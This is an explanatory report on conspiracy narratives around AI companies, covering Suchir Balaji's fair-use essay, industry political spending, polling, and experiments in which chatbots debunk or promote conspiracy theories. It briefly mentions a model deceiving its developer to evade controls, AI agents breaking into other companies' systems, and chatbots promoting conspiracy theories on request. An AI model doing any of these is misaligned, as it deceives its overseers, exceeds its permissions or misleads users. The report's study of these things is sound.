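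SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. But most of the definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm. An incident without casualties counts mainly if a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so the public may see only anonymised summaries.

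### Balaji's copyright argument

In October 2024, Balaji set out his case against OpenAI in an essay on his website, *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

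He conceded that ChatGPT rarely produces anything close to a copy of a text it was trained on. But developers copy those texts to train a model, and copying them without permission infringes copyright unless it is fair use. So the question was whether ChatGPT's use of its training data was fair use.

Balaji gave most weight to ChatGPT's effect on the market. He cited a study that found visits to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 12 per cent after ChatGPT's release. People could ask the chatbot instead of using the site whose answers had helped train it. He also pointed out that OpenAI was paying some publishers for their data, and argued that if such a market exists, taking the same kind of data for free deprives its owners of a fee. He thought ChatGPT's commercial purpose counted against it too, because it could substitute for the works it had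 learned from.

His most original step concerned how much OpenAI had taken. A critic could say "everything", because the training data contained whole works, and a defender could say "almost nothing", because the outputs are new text. Balaji tried to find a measure between the two using entropy, the mathematical measure of unpredictability. Suppose that *H*(*Y*) is the unpredictability of an output *Y* to someone who has not seen the training data *X*, and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is what remains for someone who has. The share of the output's information that comes from the training data is then

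1 − *H*(*Y*|*X*) / *H*(*Y*).

For example, if knowing the data cuts the uncertainty from 10 bits to 1, the share is 90 per cent. Balaji argued that developers raise this share when they train a chatbot to answer reliably, because reliable answers are less random. He concluded that none of the four factors seemed to favour ChatGPT.

Lawyers were not very impressed by Balaji's essay. Bradley Hulbert, the intellectual property attorney whom Garfinkle and Schwartz consulted about Balaji's value as a witness, told them it read like the work of "a really smart non-lawyer" without a thorough understanding of the subject. Another attorney told them it "misunderstands the law in some fundamental ways". Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, had already disagreed with Balaji in the original New York Times article. OpenAI said its practices were grounded in fair use.

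The obvious weakness of the entropy argument is that Balaji's measure cannot distinguish borrowed facts from borrowed prose. Copyright protects an author's expression, but anyone may use the facts. When ChatGPT gives the date of a battle, nearly all the information in its answer comes from the training data, yet giving the date doesn't infringe any historian's copyright.

His argument about markets has done better in court. The first important rulings came in 2025, and the judges disagreed:

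| Case | Ruling or settlement |
|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (February 2025) | Copying legal summaries to build a competing research tool was not fair use. The tool was not generative AI. |
| Bartz v. Anthropic (June 2025) | Training on books was fair use. Keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion. |
| Kadrey v. Meta (June 2025) | Meta won because the authors had not produced evidence of harm to their market. |

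In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and compared the authors' worry about competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, in the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison. He thought a model that floods the market with competing works could harm authors even if it copied none of their sentences, and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Balaji made a similar point about Stack Overflow. But both judges found the purpose of training highly transformative, which counts against Balaji's argument on the first fair use factor, and both rejected the argument about lost licence fees.

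Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, because it had downloaded them from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on books was lawful, so the settlement does not show that Balaji was right about training. These rulings also do not bind the court hearing the New York Times case, where Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main infringement claims to proceed in 2025. On the whole, Balaji raised a serious legal question and answered it too confidently, but he was strongest on the point that judges now argue about most.

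### Political spending

The AI industry also spends heavily on politics, and much of that spending appears in public filings. OpenAI reported $1.76 million in federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects too, reported more than $24 million.

Election donations are larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes what it sees as excessive state regulation of AI. It announced more than $100 million in commitments. Filings for the second half of that year show about $50 million in contributions, mostly from the firm and from Brockman and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Donald Trump. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New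 York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Public First Action is a type of nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, so the public knows about the gift because Anthropic announced it. Groups opposed to regulation can use the same legal form.

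None of this proves that a donation bought a particular vote, but people can reasonably worry that lawmakers will listen more to donors than to anyone else. The filings are evidence against a single globalist plan, because the largest donors are paying to defeat each other's candidates.

### From complaint to plot

Each of these complaints has a conspiracy narrative that borrows from it:

| Documented complaint | Remedy it supports | Story that borrows it |
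|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements and unexplained firings | Legal protection for staff, written reasons for dismissal | OpenAI had Balaji killed (officials found suicide) |
| Training on copyrighted work | Licences, damages, records of training data | Balaji died because of what he could tell a court (officials found suicide) |
| Withheld accident logs | Independent audits, mandatory reporting | AI companies are hiding their real purpose |
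| Political spending | Fuller disclosure of donors | Globalists control the government through AI |

The murder story changes what people ask for. People who think OpenAI punishes critics can demand that Congress pass Grassley's bill or that the company publish its contracts, but those who think it kills critics will want a homicide investigation and may find a bill about back pay almost insulting. If investigators find no homicide, the company can claim it has been cleared, even though they never examined its contracts.

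The world-plot stories do a different kind of damage because they place regulators, scientists and reporters inside the plot. An audit is then useless to the narrator, who has no auditor left to believe. In demanding the logs, Casar assumes that an honest reader could learn something from them.

Defenders of the sensational coverage can fairly reply that companies ignore dull complaints, and that millions of people heard of Balaji's objections only because Tucker Carlson and Elon Musk talked about his death. Public pressure may also have helped his parents get the medical examiner's report, though they had sued for records too.

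His essay is a good test of this defence, which holds up poorly. While he was alive, The New York Times reported his argument and its lawyers named him in their case, so his complaint reached a national audience and a court without the murder story. The deaths and accusations did bring the essay new readers, including the two lawyers who assessed it for Garfinkle and Schwartz. But one of those lawyers would speak only anonymously, because of the conspiracy theories about Balaji's death. And when Carlson interviewed Altman, he dropped the subject of copyright and pursued the murder claim. The rulings of 2025 came from lawsuits by authors and publishers, and the murder story played no part in them.

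The other complaints drew more of a response without a conspiracy narrative. OpenAI dropped its nondisparagement terms within days of an ordinary news report about contracts, and twenty members of Congress wrote to Altman about the 2026 firings within a month.

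## Who believes such stories, and do corrections work?

No pollster appears to have published a survey asking Americans whether an AI company had Suchir Balaji killed (officials found that he died by suicide) or whether AI serves a globalist plan. View counts don't measure belief, because people watch Tucker Carlson for many reasons and may share a clip without believing it. But pollsters have asked about related subjects, and psychologists have studied why people suspect plots involving AI and what changes their minds.

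### What pollsters have asked

The closest parallel to the Balaji story is the death of the financier Jeffrey Epstein in a New York jail in 2019, which officials also ruled a suicide. Change Research's *The New American Mythology* (2025), a survey of 1,590 voters, found that 63 per cent believed someone had murdered him and only 14 per cent accepted the ruling. By comparison, 24 per cent of 1,000 Americans in a 2026 poll thought someone had staged the 2024 shooting at Donald Trump's rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, according to Michigan Public's *New poll finds a majority of Americans unsure if attempts on Trump's life were real* (2026). These figures vary too widely to help much in estimating how many people believe the Balaji story, which far fewer have heard.

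Polls show plenty of suspicion of the AI industry. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) found that 46 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in technology companies to use technology responsibly. In May 2026 CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities chose gaining power and replacing workers, and smaller majorities chose scientific advances and making tasks easier. These answers do not show belief in a plot. Executives talk openly about replacing workers, and a person can think a company wants power without thinking it has a secret plan to get it.

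Party affiliation is a poor guide to the populist right's views. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris Poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, but 12 points higher in 2026. For Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Trump administration, the gap was only 1 point. The average Republican has thus been warming to OpenAI while Steve Bannon attacks its chief executive. To learn what Bannon's listeners think, a pollster would have to ask people which programmes they follow and what they think of particular claims.

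### What makes people suspect an AI system

*Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 1,897 people in total. In the first, 300 Americans rated ten statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Five were accusations against people, such as that governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly. The other five were accusations against AI itself, such as that it collects information to control humanity. Respondents who agreed with one kind usually agreed with the other.

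People who thought AI could operate without human help scored higher on these beliefs, with a correlation of 0.32 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Those who thought AI's interests matched people's scored lower, with a correlation of −0.19. The psychologists call this match "interdependence", though the term doesn't refer here to whether AI depends on people.

A survey cannot show that one belief causes another, so the team then ran experiments with invented products. In one, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, an AI system that recommends goods in a shopping app. By random assignment, some read that it needed instructions from users and others that it did not. Some also read that it aimed to maximise users' interests, and others that it aimed to maximise the developers'. The next experiment used a banking chatbot, and the last repeated the shopping experiment with 400 Americans and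 397 people in China. Participants then rated statements such as one claiming that governments or corporations use ShopWise to collect personal information "in order to control society". Their average scores on the seven-point scale were:

| Experiment | AI needs users' input | AI works alone | AI serves users | AI serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, US | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
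| Banking chatbot, US | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Shopping app, US and China | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

Each description raised the average by 0.5 to 0.9 points. These are small to medium effects, accounting for roughly 3 to 9 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The descriptions made people less sure that the claims were false, but every average stayed below 4, the middle of the scale, so the typical participant still did not believe the claims.

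In the last experiment, Americans scored higher overall than Chinese participants. Zhao's team had expected autonomy to matter more in the United States, because Americans worry more about privacy, but found no reliable difference. The description of whose interests the AI served mattered more in China, where it accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation, compared with just over 1 per cent in the United States.

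Some of the added suspicion was reasonable, since reading that an app puts its developers' interests first gives a person some grounds for thinking it might misuse personal data. The findings also create a difficulty for anyone who describes advanced AI accurately, because they have to mention the two features that raised belief in plots. Companies now sell agents that work alone for hours, and safety researchers warn that such systems may pursue goals people do not share. But a few sentences about an imaginary shopping app are very different from a public warning about catastrophe, and Zhao's team did not test whether such warnings have the same effect.

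### A scale that may measure worry

In *Dark Future*, Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025) developed an AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale using answers from 788 people in Turkey. They recruited participants through online forums, Facebook and WhatsApp, and their average age was 25. The researchers started with 49 statements and kept 30, dropping those that experts judged weak or that performed poorly in statistical tests. The final scale has five parts: global control, disinformation, human labour and intelligence, the arms race, and personal relationships. People answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

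One statement in the original pool was "AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans". This is a forecast that may turn out wrong, but it involves no secret or plotters, and many AI researchers take the possibility seriously and give arguments for it. Agreeing with it does not make someone a conspiracy theorist. Another statement is closer to a conspiracy narrative because it puts "only a handful of humans" behind a world order controlled by AI, though a person could agree with it after reading about how concentrated the industry's money and computing power are.

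The results also suggest that the scale measures a good deal of ordinary worry. Scores correlated more strongly with anxiety about losing jobs to AI (0.65) than with a general measure of conspiracy belief (0.51). The average score was about 3.7 for women and 3.6 for men, well above the middle of the scale. Averages were lowest for global control, the part that sounds most like a plot, and around 4 for the arms race and personal relationships. Participants with graduate education scored slightly higher than those whose education ended at high school. This is easier to explain if the scale measures concern about a technology that educated people read about than if it mainly measures a tendency to accept poor evidence.

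Lin's team wrote that conspiracy beliefs are "unlikely to be based on empirical evidence" and suggested that governments could use the scale to identify people prone to them. If they did, the scale could classify an AI safety researcher as a conspiracy believer for agreeing with the research. A better scale would separately measure whether people expect a harm and whether they think somebody is secretly planning it.

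### Why a plot can seem convincing

Distrust of institutions is the most familiar explanation for belief in such stories. In the Change Research survey, two-thirds of voters suspected that powerful people work in secret to shape major events. But distrust also changes with the party in power. According to AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), the share of Republicans with substantial trust in federal agencies rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 per cent. Republicans might therefore be more willing to accept a finding by the FBI. Their increased trust in federal agencies would probably have less effect on whether they accept the finding on Balaji, which came from the police and medical examiner of San Francisco, a city that many conservatives regard as badly run.

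People may also want a big event to have a big cause. McCauley and Jacques (1979) found that people thought a conspiracy more likely when an attempt on a president's life succeeded than when it failed. They noted that this need not be irrational, since a group may be more likely to succeed than a lone gunman. A single death in San Francisco is a much smaller event, but narrators make it seem bigger by connecting it with the future of AI. People who believe AI could change the world may then find a killing to protect it a more fitting explanation than private despair.

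A third explanation is that companies do keep secrets. Over four in ten voters told Change Research that conflicting accounts of an event almost always indicate a cover-up. That overstates the case, because witnesses and clerks make mistakes. But OpenAI's old exit agreements and withheld accident logs give people a reason to expect concealment.

In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, people who found AI's decisions hard to understand were no more likely to believe in plots. RAND, by contrast, expected conspiracy theories to grow partly because people cannot see how AI systems reach their answers. If the survey result holds elsewhere, publishing contracts and accident reports, which would reduce secrecy about a company's conduct, would do more to reduce suspicion than explaining how a chatbot chooses its words.

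Benjamin Dow, who studies conspiracy beliefs, proposes a more general explanation in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form of conspiracy theories* (2026). He argues that such beliefs satisfy needs for certainty, control and belonging, and that AI threatens all three. The evidence about control is mixed. Zhao's team found that people who felt AI had reduced their control over their lives believed in more plots, but seeing AI as a threat to society explained the pattern better, and feeling personally threatened did not explain it. Americans distinguish between these two threats. In a 2025 survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49 per cent called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24 per cent said the same about the risk to themselves.

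### Labels and unexpected allies

Critics often respond to these stories by calling them conspiracy theories. *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (Wood, 2016) tested whether the label makes people less likely to believe a claim. In one experiment, 150 people judged a list of historical and speculative claims headed either "conspiracy theories" or "ideas". In another, 802 people read a news article about an invented political scandal, with the accusations described as either a "conspiracy theory" or "corruption allegations". The label made no detectable difference in either experiment. Wood had not expected this, and suggested that films and television have given conspiracy theories a romantic image, or that people now use the term for everyday political gossip.

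A correction may work better when it comes from someone with no obvious reason to make it. Berinsky (2017), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, studied the false rumour that President Obama's health law would create "death panels" to decide whether patients deserved care. A denial from a Republican, whose party opposed the law, was more persuasive than one from a Democrat. Berinsky also warned that repeating a rumour to deny it can strengthen it by making it more familiar. For stories about AI companies, the equivalent messenger would be an industry critic whom populist audiences already trust. The mRNA researcher Robert Malone partly played this role when he told Alex Jones that the AI cancer vaccine was hype, although he was disputing the product and not the depopulation story.

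### Arguing with a chatbot

Earlier research suggested that corrections have modest effects, which often shrink or disappear among committed believers. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) attracted wide attention for a much larger effect. It reported that a short conversation with a chatbot cut belief by about 20 per cent among 2,190 believers, and that the reduction was still there two months later. Participants described a theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. The AI summarised the theory in a statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rated their confidence again.

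Later experiments have tried to find out why this works. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two with 2,193 people, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The first used a version of GPT-4 and produced these results:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
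| Answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The experiment was too small to detect differences smaller than about 6 points, so the other versions may still differ slightly. In the second experiment, which used the newer GPT-5.2, the standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for a chat about an unrelated subject. A single written message that answered the participant's own reasons lowered it by 11.8 points.

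These effects are large for a conversation of a few minutes, but most believers still believed afterwards. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 17 per cent in the first experiment and 23 per cent in the second ended below it after the standard conversation. Most of the others became less certain.

The effect does not seem to depend on people being in awe of AI. The three psychologists pooled their newest data with the 2024 experiments and found a larger effect among people who trusted AI, but belief still fell by about 11 points among those with fairly low trust. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked on participants who believed they were talking to a person. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, took this to mean that the quality of the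 arguments matters more than who makes them. Berinsky's result does not necessarily conflict with this, since his participants read a brief denial, and people with little evidence to assess have more reason to consider who is speaking.

### When the facts are still coming in

The Balaji story spread before officials had released their evidence, which made it harder to correct with facts. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots in similar conditions. They recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views within days of the Butler shooting, and 1,042 about a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A chatbot conversation of about seven minutes lowered belief by roughly 7 points more than an unrelated chat, and about 6 points more than a list of 15 checked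 facts.

After the Butler shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the chatbot relied less on facts than in conversations about older theories. It more often advised caution until more was known and asked what evidence would support or weaken people's suspicions. After Kirk's death, it had more facts and used them. The effect was about the same in both cases, perhaps because new beliefs, too, have little evidence behind them and are not yet firmly held.

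The evidence for lasting benefits is weaker. Two months after the Butler experiment, people who had talked to the chatbot were less inclined to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. But the Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan a few weeks later. In 34 of those conversations, the AI also wrongly told people that nobody had murdered Kirk, a dangerous error when the aim is to restore trust in official accounts.

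### Chatbots can also spread the stories

Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version, with its safeguards, changed belief almost as much in both directions. People rated the chatbot that argued for the theory as more informative, and its arguments as stronger, than the one that argued against it.

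Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the increase in belief to about 4.6 points and barely reduced its ability to debunk. In a later test of newer systems, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

Some belief remained even when the AI had to be truthful, because it could select true facts and omit their context. People do this too. A real bruise or a missing camera recording can make murder seem likely if nobody mentions that the door was locked.

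In the experiments, belief fell below its starting point when a second conversation corrected the false claims. Debunking also reduced the share of people who said they would post in favour of a theory by about 24 percentage points, while the chatbots that promoted theories increased that share by less than 9. People may be more careful about a claim when their own reputation is at stake. But these were practice posts in a study, and followers of a popular show might gain approval by sharing the same claim.

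### What might work with this audience

Party does not seem to be a major obstacle to correcting these beliefs. In the Butler and Kirk experiments, Republicans began with stronger conspiracy beliefs, but the conversations worked about as well for them as for Democrats. *Just the Facts* found no reliable party difference either, although its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Even among people who said most of their friends and family shared the belief, the conversations lowered it by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did.

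Recruitment is a bigger problem, because the participants had signed up for online studies, whereas a loyal *War Room* listener has little reason to spend seven minutes arguing with a chatbot. The experiments did not require anyone to choose between a correction and a favourite host, or to return to a daily programme. The two-month result from 2024 is encouraging, but it does not show that a correction would last if people kept hearing the original claim.

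Someone who thinks OpenAI killed a critic has a particular reason to distrust ChatGPT on the subject. The experiments measured general trust in AI, not suspicion that the chatbot's maker committed murder. But the single-message result suggests that a chatbot may not be necessary. A friend, a reporter or a guest on the programme could present the same evidence, provided that it addresses the listener's actual reasons for believing the story. For someone troubled by the supposedly cut camera wires, the building's entry log is a better reply than a general assurance that the police did their job. This approach suits the Balaji claim because officials have published specific evidence for suicide. Claims about a secret globalist purpose are harder to answer with records.

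Corrections can also weaken reasonable suspicions. One question in the Butler and Kirk experiments asked whether there were "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind the attacks. Agreement fell by more than 7 points after the conversations, and the team counted that as a success. But some facts are nearly always undisclosed soon after an attack, so some participants may have given up a reasonable suspicion along with an unfounded claim. This would be a serious problem for corrections of stories about AI companies. A good correction would persuade someone that the evidence points to suicide in Balaji's death while leaving them just as concerned about OpenAI's exit agreements and withheld logs. Researchers could test for this by asking separately about the murder claim and the documented complaints, before and after the conversation.

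## How are safety advocates cast as conspirators themselves?

Some conspiracy narratives also cast AI safety advocates as villains. In 2025 and 2026, opponents accused them of secretly serving effective-altruist donors, Anthropic, Elon Musk or the AI industry as a whole. The accusers included a conservative publisher, a political adviser to President Trump, OpenAI's lawyers and critics on the left. Most of them inferred a hidden purpose from real funding or personal ties.

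### Humans First

Joe Allen, who writes about transhumanism, was a correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room* until he left to help start Humans First, a campaign against the power of AI companies. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account of the group's origins. Allen said talks about the group began in the summer of 2025 with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that researches and lobbies on AI risk. Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California in January 2026, and CAIS lent it money to get started.

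Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan movement with separate left and right coalitions. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, led the right coalition. She was also among the first to promote the false theory that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. In April the group became purely conservative, with Kremer as its chair. Allen, who had wanted to avoid party labels, left.

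*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in Jordan Schachtel's The Dossier, gives a more sinister account of the same events. It claims that effective altruists built Humans First as "a censorship vehicle" and then disguised it to appeal to conservatives. The charge in the title is astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign organised or funded from above as a spontaneous citizens' movement.

Many of the factual claims are right. Zhang and Agarwal did found the group while working at CAIS, which had received grants from Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in EA and money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Dossier puts the grants at more than $12 million. Transformer reports more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024.

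The Dossier also complains that the founders did not advertise their jobs at CAIS and that the group's website didn't mention them. But Humans First didn't keep the connection secret. At a town hall in New York in March, a reporter from Spitfire News asked where the money came from, and an organiser replied that CAIS had incubated the group. Humans First's first post on social media was a magazine profile of Allen that mentioned his years on *War Room*. Still, most supporters never ask an organiser about money, so the group should have said on its website that CAIS incubated it.

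Kremer's own answers are less satisfactory. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not given to CAIS for several years, and that the group was already separate from CAIS when she joined. It was a separate corporation by then, but two CAIS employees had just created it, and people from CAIS had asked around for a conservative to lead half of it. Months later she told Transformer that the group still had not repaid the loan, but would not say how large it was. The group did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders.

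The Dossier's claim about a hidden purpose has far less support. The article argues that effective altruists say "safety" when they mean control over what AI systems may say, but it cites no message, plan or draft law in which Humans First seeks to restrict political speech. The group's known campaigns are about other things. It supported a Florida bill to require a parent's permission for children to have accounts with companion chatbots. In May 2026 it published a letter in which more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked the president to require government approval of "potentially dangerous frontier AI systems" before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

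Either policy could affect speech. Spitfire News pointed out that checking children's ages may require adults to upload identity documents. An official who can block a model could also pressure its maker over politics. These risks are good reasons to oppose or rewrite a law, but they do not show that its supporters secretly want censorship. Kremer, for one, complains that the technology companies "deplatformed President Trump".

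The accusation may also seem better supported than it is. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* credits David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, with calling Humans First "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language". The same phrase appears in The Dossier, so a reader of both might think two people had reached the same conclusion independently, when one probably borrowed it from the other.

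The Dossier treats the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* as part of the same operation. The declaration came out of a conference of about 90 political and civic leaders in New Orleans in January 2026, and Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it alongside trade unions and progressive groups. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, announced the declaration on its website, where Hardin (2026) described the range of its supporters in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. The institute is also listed as a signatory on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Dossier accepts that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI may be genuine, but accuses the organisers of having "harvested" them. Campaigners of every kind look for people who already agree with them, and these organisers did so openly, under their own name.

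Allen is also a poor fit for the role of a prop. He was using the phrase "Humans First" for his views by May 2025, before the talks with CAIS that he describes. He told Transformer that he had never believed AI would lead to collective ruin, but thought the warnings could be the basis of a social movement even if they were exaggerated. A critic could reasonably object to recruiting people with warnings that a founder thinks are overstated, but that objection has nothing to do with censorship, and Allen stated his view openly.

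Whether Humans First is astroturf depends on which part of it one looks at. National activists set it up, but the local residents with whom it hosted a protest against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in July 2026 had been protesting before it arrived. A Transformer reporter who attended found more than 30 protesters, including Democrats, Republicans and people who were neither, and hardly any knew more about Humans First than its name. A Republican consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in one of the group's photographs were AI-generated. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that conservative outlets were disavowing the group and that critics objected to the liberals with anti-Trump signs at its events. The group's spokesman, Chris Barron, replied that Trump's movement had also been built on winning converts.

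Kremer makes a similar accusation against her critics. She told Transformer that the technology companies had "bought off everybody in Washington DC", and told the Washington Examiner that many people would not speak out because they had taken the industry's money. Some of her critics do work for groups involved in this fight. Schachtel is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action. Nathan Leamer, who likened Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille, helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, the industry-funded political group. But working for an industry group doesn't prove that somebody sold their opinions, any more than a loan from CAIS proves that Kremer is a censor.

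### The memo about effective altruism

In September 2026 a memo attacking effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. According to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, the adviser wrote that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as one of the people who built its network. The adviser also named Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy devoted to AI safety, and called these ties "The Anthropic knot".

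Both Amodeis deny belonging to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Her brother has told interviewers he is not a member. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

These denials are hard to test, because a loose movement has no membership list and a person can share its ideas while disliking its name. Jobs, grants and investments are easier to check. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic and the family connection is public, so it is fair to say that Anthropic has close historical ties to effective altruism. Calling Amodei one of the movement's founders is a much bigger claim, and nothing Curi and Caputo quote from the memo supports it.

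EA donors fund AI safety research openly, though the word "pipeline" makes the funding sound secret. For the memo's theory to hold, researchers would have to be issuing warnings they don't believe, or be worried only because of the money. But people outside the movement share the worry. In the same month, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for slower development, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

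The rest of the memo relies on association. It lists veganism, abortion, concern for shrimp and rights for "digital minds" as things likely to offend conservatives, without directly tying any of them to Amodei. It also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known fraudster. Readers can conclude that Amodei puts "shrimp over families" without the author having to state or defend that claim.

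Trump's allies also had a political reason to single out Amodei. They told Curi and Caputo that he made an easy target, and one person close to the administration said he embodied a "globalist approach to innovation". Effective altruism has drawn hostility from a Democratic donor as well as Trump's supporters. The donor, who has money in an AI company, told the same reporters that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

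The day after their report, the conservative Washington Free Beacon published *'Suicidal Compassion'* (Sibarium, 2026), an article about Anthropic employees who think AI systems might deserve moral consideration. It opens with Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on the document that Anthropic uses to train its model's values. In a May 2025 blog post, Carlsmith argued that AI systems might soon be conscious and that mistreating them could be a moral catastrophe comparable to slavery. Sibarium also quotes his qualification: "I'm not saying AI is slavery."

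This is criticism of a published opinion, and it raises a fair question about whose values go into a widely used product. It becomes a conspiracy narrative only if somebody adds that Anthropic's staff are secretly preparing to side with machines against people. The headline, "Anthropic Officials Who Think AI Might Be Justified in Going Rogue", comes close, but the article's opening passages are about how people should treat conscious machines. Someone can think cruelty to such a machine would be wrong and still work to prevent it from rebelling, as many people do with dangerous animals.

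### Do warnings of disaster serve the companies?

Critics on the right and the left have suggested that talk of catastrophe is good for business. On 24 November 2026, a day before the dispute over AI and free will began, Blaze Media ran *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), an opinion column on Anthropic's stock market debut. Wilcox attributed the company's valuation of about $1.5 trillion to a long campaign to influence regulation, amplify fear and rig the industry's rules. Wilcox's examples include federal restrictions that could hurt competitors and the suspicion Anthropic has cast on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

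Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks made the same charge against Amodei's November proposals for federal legislation, calling them "regulatory capture". Sacks also objected that if a federal department had to approve every model, officials could press companies about what their systems may say, much as conservatives believe the previous administration pressed social media companies. Sundance (2026) summarised this objection with approval in *The Federal Dept of AI?* and escalated it into a warning of a "comprehensive takeover of all information".

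The left-wing version is older. In 2024 Politico reported that CAIS was lobbying Congress heavily about severe harms from AI while people in the technology industry funded it. Critics suggested that CAIS and similar groups were a "smokescreen" whose warnings of extinction would help the biggest AI companies get the policies they wanted. CAIS and the other groups disputed this. Spitfire News revived the theory after the New York town hall. Its reporter had seen a Washington metro carriage full of ads for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and wondered whether such predictions were reverse psychology, meant to persuade the government to let big AI companies do whatever it takes to save humanity. The reporter stopped short of saying that everyone at the town hall had been fooled.

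All these accounts draw on much the same documented facts. Anthropic lobbies for rules and could profit from them, some donors to safety groups also hold shares in AI companies, and some chief executives talk about extinction. Wilcox, Sacks and those who believe the smokescreen theory infer that the warnings serve the companies. The stronger versions add that people make the warnings for that reason.

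That inference is weak when applied to the advocates. The halt that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want would destroy the companies' most valuable business. Humans First asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Advocates could still help the companies unintentionally, because frightening people makes the products sound powerful, but that would not involve a plot.

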